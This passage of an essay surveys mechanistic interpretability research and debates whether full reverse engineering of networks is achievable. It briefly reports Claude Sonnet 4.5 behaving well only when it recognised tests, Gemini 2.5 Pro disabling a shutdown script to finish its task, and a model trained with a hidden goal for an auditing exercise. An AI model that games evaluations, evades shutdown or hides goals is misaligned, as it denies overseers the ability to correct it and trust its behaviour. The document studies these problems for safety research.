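| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the network's paths and check fewer inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the head | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The first proof is the lookup table again. The second relies on the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated inputs built from them. In the third, much smaller numbers get almost no attention, so the proof can group them together and assume the worst case for them.

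Shorter proofs are less accurate because they have to use the worst case for whatever they don't explain. Suppose the right answer leads by 1, and three unexplained parts of the network can each reduce that lead by up to 0.4. Their effects might nearly cancel in practice, but unless the proof shows why, it has to allow for a total loss of 1.2 and count the answer as wrong. These worst-case errors can grow quickly as they pass through a network. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately, the worst case became so bad that the proof guaranteed nothing useful, although the real error was small.

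Some evidence suggests that the test measures understanding. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was better for networks that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely. The test is also harder to cheat than Christiano's replacement test, because every unexplained part of a proof either lengthens it or weakens the guarantee. But a guarantee about average accuracy doesn't rule out rare mistakes, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no really new insights about the networks. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases instead of worst cases.

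### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has roughly followed that suggestion. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of a network's performance, deduced from the network's weights rather than by running it on examples. In practice, ARC tests whether the estimate is as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

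ARC has spent most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time and update their neurons after each. The smallest of those it describes has two neurons and 10 parameters, and reads two numbers, so it has to pick the smaller. Its weights are close to a version that ARC wrote by hand, in which the final activations are

ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

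where x₁ and x₂ are the first and second numbers. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the activations are 0 and 2. The second neuron is active, which tells the output layer that the second number is smaller. The trained network's weights don't match perfectly, so it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, when the numbers are almost equal. ARC's analysis predicted this rate.

ARC also has a stricter test for full understanding, called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, how unlikely each fact used in the explanation would be by chance, plus any surprise left over in the network's performance. For example, the sign of a weight counts as 1 bit, and two numbers that agree to within 1 part in 2,048 count as about 11. The explanation is complete if the total is no more than the amount of optimisation that went into choosing the network. The total for the 10-parameter network was about 40 bits.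 ARC considers that a plausible amount of optimisation for the network's training, so it is fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding.

The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands this network. An explanation that checked every case separately would have been too long, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases.

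Researchers who studied a network with 16 neurons and 432 parameters haven't managed to explain it. The network reads ten numbers and gives the right answer 95.3 per cent of the time. They worked out roughly what five of its neurons do. One stores the largest number before the latest one, ignoring negative numbers, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds that earlier number. If the network has read 2 and then 9, these neurons hold 2 and 7.

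The other three neurons help to calculate the largest number with one position left out, which is useful for finding the second-largest. For the sequence 2, 9, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 9, 5 and 9. The odd one out, 5, is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that was right 99 per cent of the time, more often than the trained one.

This example shows why rebuilding a network isn't enough to understand it. The handmade version has 22 neurons, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to them. Their version shows one way to do the task, but the trained network may do it differently. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have many strong connections, and small errors in describing each neuron matter more as the descriptions build on one another. People who worked on the problem after ARC published it have found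 patterns in more of the neurons. One of them reported that removing almost any neuron badly reduced the network's accuracy, so the unexplained ones can't simply be spare.

The 432-parameter network is harder to understand than the addition network, which has more than 200,000 parameters, partly because the addition network repeats itself. The same formula, with different frequencies and phases, covers most of its neurons, much as with the rotated curve detectors. The two networks were also held to different standards. Nanda and colleagues called their algorithm fully reverse engineered without explaining how the MLP multiplied, and even Yip and colleagues' proof left a large gap. The largest network ARC has more or less understood by its own standard has 32 parameters. The limit may be higher, because the next largest network it has studied seriously is the one with 432.

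In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), Hilton still described these networks as "uninterpreted models". He proposed matching the accuracy of random sampling as a practical target short of complete understanding. ARC would consider even that a major breakthrough for most of the larger networks in the collection, including the one with 432 parameters.

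## Why aim for this level of detail, and is the aim reasonable for large models?

Nobody has yet explained ARC's 432-parameter network, so hoping to fully explain a model with billions of parameters may seem odd. Researchers who do hope for this mostly rely on four arguments, all of which appear in Olah's essays.

### Units as the variables of a program

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares interpreting a network to working out what a program does when the source code is missing. The weights are like the program's instructions, the architecture is like the processor that runs them, and the activations are like the program's memory. A neuron or feature is like a variable. His argument goes roughly as follows:

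1. A network has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by going through them.
2. The weights are a finite description of what it does with all of them, so people might understand it by reading the weights.
3. A weight only specifies how one activation affects another, so nobody can read it without knowing what both activations stand for.
4. Researchers therefore have to divide the activations into parts that they can understand separately.

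Someone who doesn't know whether x is a price or a temperature can't tell what the instruction y = x + 5 means. Dividing the activations into parts also saves work. A layer that stores 100 independent yes-or-no properties has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, but a reader needs only 100 descriptions, one for each property.

Olah now thinks that even real inputs vary in too many ways for us to understand a network by studying only its behaviour on them. For example, almost any object could enter a photograph from any side. He used to favour this approach, which has the appeal that real inputs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

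Olah disagrees with those who think modularity, a network's division into large parts with separate jobs, is the key to understanding it. He argues that modularity makes a program easier to understand but isn't essential. A program written as one giant function would be difficult to read, but one whose memory had no meaningful variables would be "terrifying".

A harder objection to answer is that programs have variables because people wrote them that way, whereas nobody designed a trained network to be read. Olah replies that activation functions make networks more likely to put features on single neurons, much as processors that work on bytes make programs more likely to store information in bytes. He accepts that many neurons don't fit this pattern. So his argument supports looking for units that can be understood separately, which needn't be neurons, but it doesn't show that they exist.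 If a network had no such units, the same argument would imply that nobody could read it.

### Small claims as a foundation

Olah (2023) argues in *Interpretability Dreams* that it is too easy to find evidence for a false theory when researchers start with the question that matters, such as whether a model is honest, and look for the answer directly. A network contains many computations that correlate with whatever a researcher has in mind.

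Suppose one layer of an image network has neurons for snouts, fur and eyes, and only the next layer combines them to detect a dog's head. A researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the earlier layer, to predict whether a picture shows a dog's head. The probe is very accurate because it combines the three kinds of neuron itself, but the researcher concludes that the earlier layer has a dog-head detector. Examining the weights would show that the network doesn't combine these features until the next layer.

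The argument for this level of detail assumes that researchers can test claims about small circuits almost as strictly as claims in mathematics, and that with enough effort they could break claims about a whole model down into claims about circuits. They could then use the smaller claims as a foundation for checking the larger ones.

The second premise is much weaker than the first. Errors build up when descriptions of units depend on one another, as they did in Gross and colleagues' compact proofs. Olah replies that researchers wouldn't normally work at this level. Mathematicians rarely argue from axioms, and programmers rarely think in machine instructions, but both can return to them to settle a doubt. However, mathematicians already know how to connect their theorems to the axioms. For chat models, the best traced circuits explain answers to particular prompts, such as the one about Dallas,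 and it's unclear how to get from these to a general claim about honesty.

### Behaviour that tests miss

Olah wants to support safety claims such as "a model will never lie". These claims apply to every input, but testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. The network's units and weights compute everything it does, so a complete account of them would include whatever could produce a lie, even if no test had ever triggered it.

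Good test results can be misleading, as they were for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes how the model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero on the company's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The subtraction might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, if the direction also carried something related to misalignment, but Nanda and colleagues doubt this.

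The example supports Olah's worry about tests, but the researchers needed only one direction to find the problem, because they already suspected what it was. A complete account would be most valuable for behaviour that nobody suspects.

Even then, a list of units would leave out what the units can do together. A network with 1,000 units needs 1,000 descriptions, but it has about 166 million sets of three units, and some harmful behaviour might depend on just one of those sets. Olah hopes that a complete set of features would give researchers something to enumerate, but calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

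A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Leo Gao, took the objection further. The commenter argued that being certain of the answer to even one question about a model requires knowing all the details of the network, since any part of it might overturn the answer. Less certain arguments might still be useful, but the commenter thought that even these are difficult to make in practice because of self-repair, in which some components compensate for changes to others.

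An account that covers 99 per cent of a model may be much less than 99 per cent as useful for this purpose, because the behaviour that nobody suspects could depend on the remaining 1 per cent.

### Do the same units recur across models?

The fourth argument is that if different models develop the same units, understanding one model will help with understanding the next. Olah and colleagues imagined something like a periodic table of features. If units didn't recur across models, they thought, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

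Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this under favourable conditions. They compared five versions of GPT-2 medium that had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. For each neuron in one version, they:

1. found the neuron in another version whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens;
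2. subtracted the best correlation they could get with random mixtures of that version's neurons;
3. averaged the result over the four other versions.

A neuron counted as universal if this score was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.85, and whose best matches with random mixtures average 0.25, scores 0.6 and passes. The subtraction matters because a layer has so many neurons that some random mixture will resemble almost anything a little.

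Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) passed. The share was also about 1.3 per cent in Pythia-160M, and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small.

The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. The most common kind fired for one word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a neuron that responded most strongly to the letter itself and more weakly to tokens beginning with it. Other neurons fired after a comma or in medical texts. One neuron in the last layer seems to affect the model's confidence, because raising its activation made the next-token probabilities more even while mostly preserving their order.

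Many features can recur across models even when few neurons are universal. Suppose a neuron in one model responds to a feature f, while two neurons in another model compute f + g and f − g, where g is an unrelated feature that varies as much as f. Both models contain f, since adding the two neurons' activations gives 2f. But the first model's neuron has a correlation of only 0.71 with either of them. If the best random mixture of neurons scores 0.25, subtracting that baseline leaves 0.46, which is too low for the neuron to count as universal.

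The share also depends heavily on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied five versions of GPT-2 small three-quarters of the way through training:

| Minimum score | Universal neurons |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.4% |

Nandan and colleagues' 5.7 per cent and Gurnee and colleagues' 4.2 per cent come from different methods, so the higher figure doesn't show that the lower one was too low. Nandan and colleagues compared each neuron with one other model at a time, and used only 5 million tokens. They also found that over 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal later in training.

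They report that switching off all the universal neurons greatly changed the model's predictions, while switching off all the others changed them very little. If this means the model barely needs about 94 per cent of its MLP neurons, the result is surprising enough that someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

Comparing models of different sizes is also difficult. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the best correlation with a random mixture may increase with model size. A neuron whose best match has a correlation of 0.75 passes if the random mixtures reach 0.2 but fails if they reach 0.3. This could explain why GPT-2 medium seems to have a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small. Learned features don't solve the problem either, since sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only some of their latents. However,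 the latents that rarely match tend to lie in small groups of directions that recur, so two autoencoders may divide the same region differently.

Broader patterns recur more reliably. In all five versions of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common after the middle layers, and neurons that lower it become common at the very end of the network. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same pattern in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four models with different random starting points had very similar large-scale structure.

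On this evidence, someone studying a new model will know roughly what kinds of neuron to expect and where, but will have to identify most of the individual neurons again. This is much less reusable knowledge than a periodic table would offer. Models with different training data and architectures could have even less in common.

### Is this the wrong level?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) gave a well-known reason to doubt that studying small parts leads to understanding the whole. They applied neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502 chip while it ran three early video games. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods gave the right answer.

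They had the complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor. They measured how transistors responded to the brightness of the screen, looked for patterns in their activity, and removed them one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong. But it would be wrong to call one of these a Donkey Kong transistor, because it does some simple operation that only that game happened to need. The methods found plenty of structure in the data but didn't recover how the chip processes information.

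Removing a part to learn what it does can mislead. Suppose program A adds 2 and 1 (10 + 01 = 11 in binary) and program B adds 1 and 1 (01 + 01 = 10). Only program B has to carry a digit, so removing the gate that handles the carry breaks B and leaves A unharmed. Someone who tested only these programs might call it the "program B gate", even though it carries digits for any program. They would see this if they worked out that the gate is on when both of its inputs are 1, and that its output goes to the next column.

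The study is strong evidence against relying on responses and ablation alone. It is weaker evidence against the work on curve detectors, where researchers also read the weights and built working copies. But having the connections isn't enough, since Jonas and Kording had those too. They also knew that a satisfactory explanation of the chip would describe adders and registers. These are made of many transistors, so even a perfect account of each transistor would leave a lot to explain.

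Olah largely agrees that neurons aren't the only level worth studying. In *Interpretability Dreams*, he repeats an earlier comparison of studying circuits to studying tiny veins, and asks whether networks also have larger structures, like a heart or a respiratory system. He hopes researchers will find such structures once they have a foundation for checking them.

His most developed example is families of features. A large database can be understandable because it has a structure, and the same may be true of a network. The curve neurons differ mainly in orientation, and some language models seem to have neurons for a particular token in a particular language. If a model had one such neuron for each of 1,000 tokens in each of 20 languages, a single rule with blanks for the token and the language would describe all 20,000 neurons.

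Small parts can also explain large-scale behaviour. Olah gives the example of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. When these heads form during training, the curve of the model's error has a visible bump. Researchers can develop theories of large-scale behaviour first, as they studied heredity before discovering DNA's role, but they can use a theory of the parts to find where those theories will fail.

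Most of Olah's evidence for larger structures comes from image networks. In 2023, he said that superposition hides these structures in language models. If Cammarata is right that superposition is unimportant, researchers need another explanation for why they have been hard to find there.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Neel Nanda, whose team explained how a small network does modular addition, no longer thinks complete reverse engineering is the best goal. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he described a more modest hope of identifying 90 per cent of the concepts a model uses 90 per cent of the time, and combining this with other safety methods. By December, his team at Google DeepMind had announced a move to what it calls pragmatic interpretability.

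The team now starts with a safety problem and looks for a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that would show progress towards solving the problem. It tries the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve looking inside the model. The team still welcomes exploratory work, but tries to find a way to test its value after about two weeks.

Part of the case for this comes from the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reproduced activations, without knowing how much a given improvement mattered. Tests on particular tasks were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built from latents to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts was sufficient, and autoencoders did no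 better. The team still finds autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

Another case involved no internal methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

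*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also lists reasons complete reverse engineering still seems far off. Superposition may extend across layers, self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret, and modern systems take many steps and use outside tools. Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming efficient enough for the largest systems.

The team thinks ambitious work is one bet among several and that researchers should judge it by what it helps them do. It doesn't claim that such work is useless or should stop. The team says it is giving up "in a strictly technical sense", but only on complete reverse engineering.

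This evidence counts against sparse autoencoders more than against the general aim, because a better kind of unit might do well on the tasks where autoencoders did badly. Proxy tasks are also easiest to design for known problems, but one of the main reasons to want a complete account is to find unknown ones.

Some tasks do test discovery. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams tried to work out what it was. The test was imperfect because the teams had access to a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, and a good search of it could reveal the goal.

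A commenter on the announcement objected to choosing research by its expected impact, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much to do. But the team thinks the field already does more than enough, because researchers enjoy it.

### The case for continuing

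Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI, but his essay, published a few days after DeepMind's, gives only his own views. He compares complete understanding to using a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program while it runs. Programmers without one often make the program print a few values at a time, which can mislead them. With a debugger, they may immediately see that several of their assumptions were wrong.

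He also thinks understanding is more likely to remain useful as AI systems change. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. Similarly, a safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning on a new kind of model.

The DeepMind team worries that ambitious research has no clear measure of progress. Gao disagrees and suggests two tests:

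- **Feature quality:** replace a unit's activations with ones predicted from its description, and check whether the model still performs as well.
- **Circuit faithfulness:** use a method such as causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

He admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests. Researchers therefore have to use weaker ones and make them stricter over time.

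Gao's main evidence of progress is the work on weight-sparse transformers. A well-known circuit from 2022 for a simple task, working out which of two people a sentence should name next, contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and it didn't explain the MLP blocks. Gao says his team can now explain tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team trained new models to be readable, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one. Neurons chosen at random from his sparse models are also much less interpretable than those in the circuits.

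Gao hopes this work will lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and that what researchers learn from it will help with GPT-2. But he says full understanding may not be possible.

Barez and colleagues compare the two approaches as part of a survey of six research orientations. Their ratings summarise the choice well:

| | Pragmatic | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
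| Goal | Immediate safety measures without complete understanding | Complete causal understanding, whatever the cost |
| Test of success | Performance on proxy tasks | Explanations that are faithful and predict activations |
| Time to impact | Short | Long |
| Scalability | High | Low |
| Robustness to deception by the model | Medium | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The high rating for robustness describes what a complete account could offer. Barez and colleagues note that the results of ambitious work still come mainly from small, controlled settings, and it's unclear whether they will transfer to the largest models. A company that has to assess a large model this year can't choose the more robust option, because nobody has produced it.

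The disagreement is partly about what the unexplained part of a network contains. The DeepMind team thinks networks have some clear structure that explains the main influences on their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, most of which it is willing to leave unexplained. This makes sense if dangerous behaviour depends on the clear structure, but if it could depend on the tail, partial accounts may miss it, however well they do on current tasks. Evidence from today's models can't settle which will be true of future ones.

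### Could AI systems do the work?

Labour is no longer a good reason to think that labelling every neuron is impossible. Transluce's automated system has already described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which would take one person about 230 years of full-time work at an hour per neuron.

Automation helps less with the other objections. A full account also needs the connections between units, and tracing these is harder than writing descriptions, though Barez and colleagues report that automated systems have begun to find and explain circuits as well as single features. Automation also doesn't help if a network has no separately understandable units, because the labels will be bad however quickly they are produced.

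Someone also has to check the results. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample, perhaps 5 per cent, without knowing which explanations have already passed other tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, this would be about 23,000 explanations. At ten minutes each, one person would need nearly two years to review them, so the work is feasible for a team.

A random sample is good for estimating the overall error rate. If 10 per cent of the descriptions are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will usually give a figure within 2 percentage points of that. It is much worse at finding rare mistakes that matter. If ten descriptions in the whole model hide a dangerous function, a 5 per cent sample has only about a 40 per cent chance of including any of them, and the reviewer would still have to notice the problem. Reviewing every description that sounds dangerous wouldn't fix this, because it would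 miss a dangerous neuron mislabelled "wheels".

A second AI system could check every description, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first system gets 10 per cent of descriptions wrong. If the second independently misses 10 per cent of errors, 1 per cent of all descriptions will be wrong and go unnoticed. If it has exactly the same blind spots as the first, the figure will be 10 per cent. Systems trained on similar text, or built from the same model, may well share blind spots. Barez and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, in which developers use automated interpretability to improve the models that later do the interpreting. Scores could then rise without any gain in understanding.

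Their other suggestions are more direct tests of the system. Auditors can give it units whose functions people already know, or plant units designed to fool it. They can ask it to explain the same unit several times and investigate any disagreements, and they can test some of its explanations by changing activations. When developers retrain the model under study, auditors should recheck the old explanations.

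Olah also worries about relying on AI to judge whether AI is safe. If the AI explaining a model is untrustworthy, interpretability may fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods, when its main value was supposed to be that it works differently. He compares a fully automated account to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which people can accept without being able to follow. He would like people to do the analysis themselves if at all possible, but he accepts that it may have to be automated. A possible middle ground is for AI to speed up the work while people verify the important parts.

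This arrangement works much better for some claims than for others. An AI system might take weeks to discover that a model judges nesting by averaging open brackets, but a person could test that claim in minutes by giving the model a very long list. There is no such quick test for the claim that no unit in the model helps it deceive people. A person would have to check the whole account, including every unit the system had called harmless.
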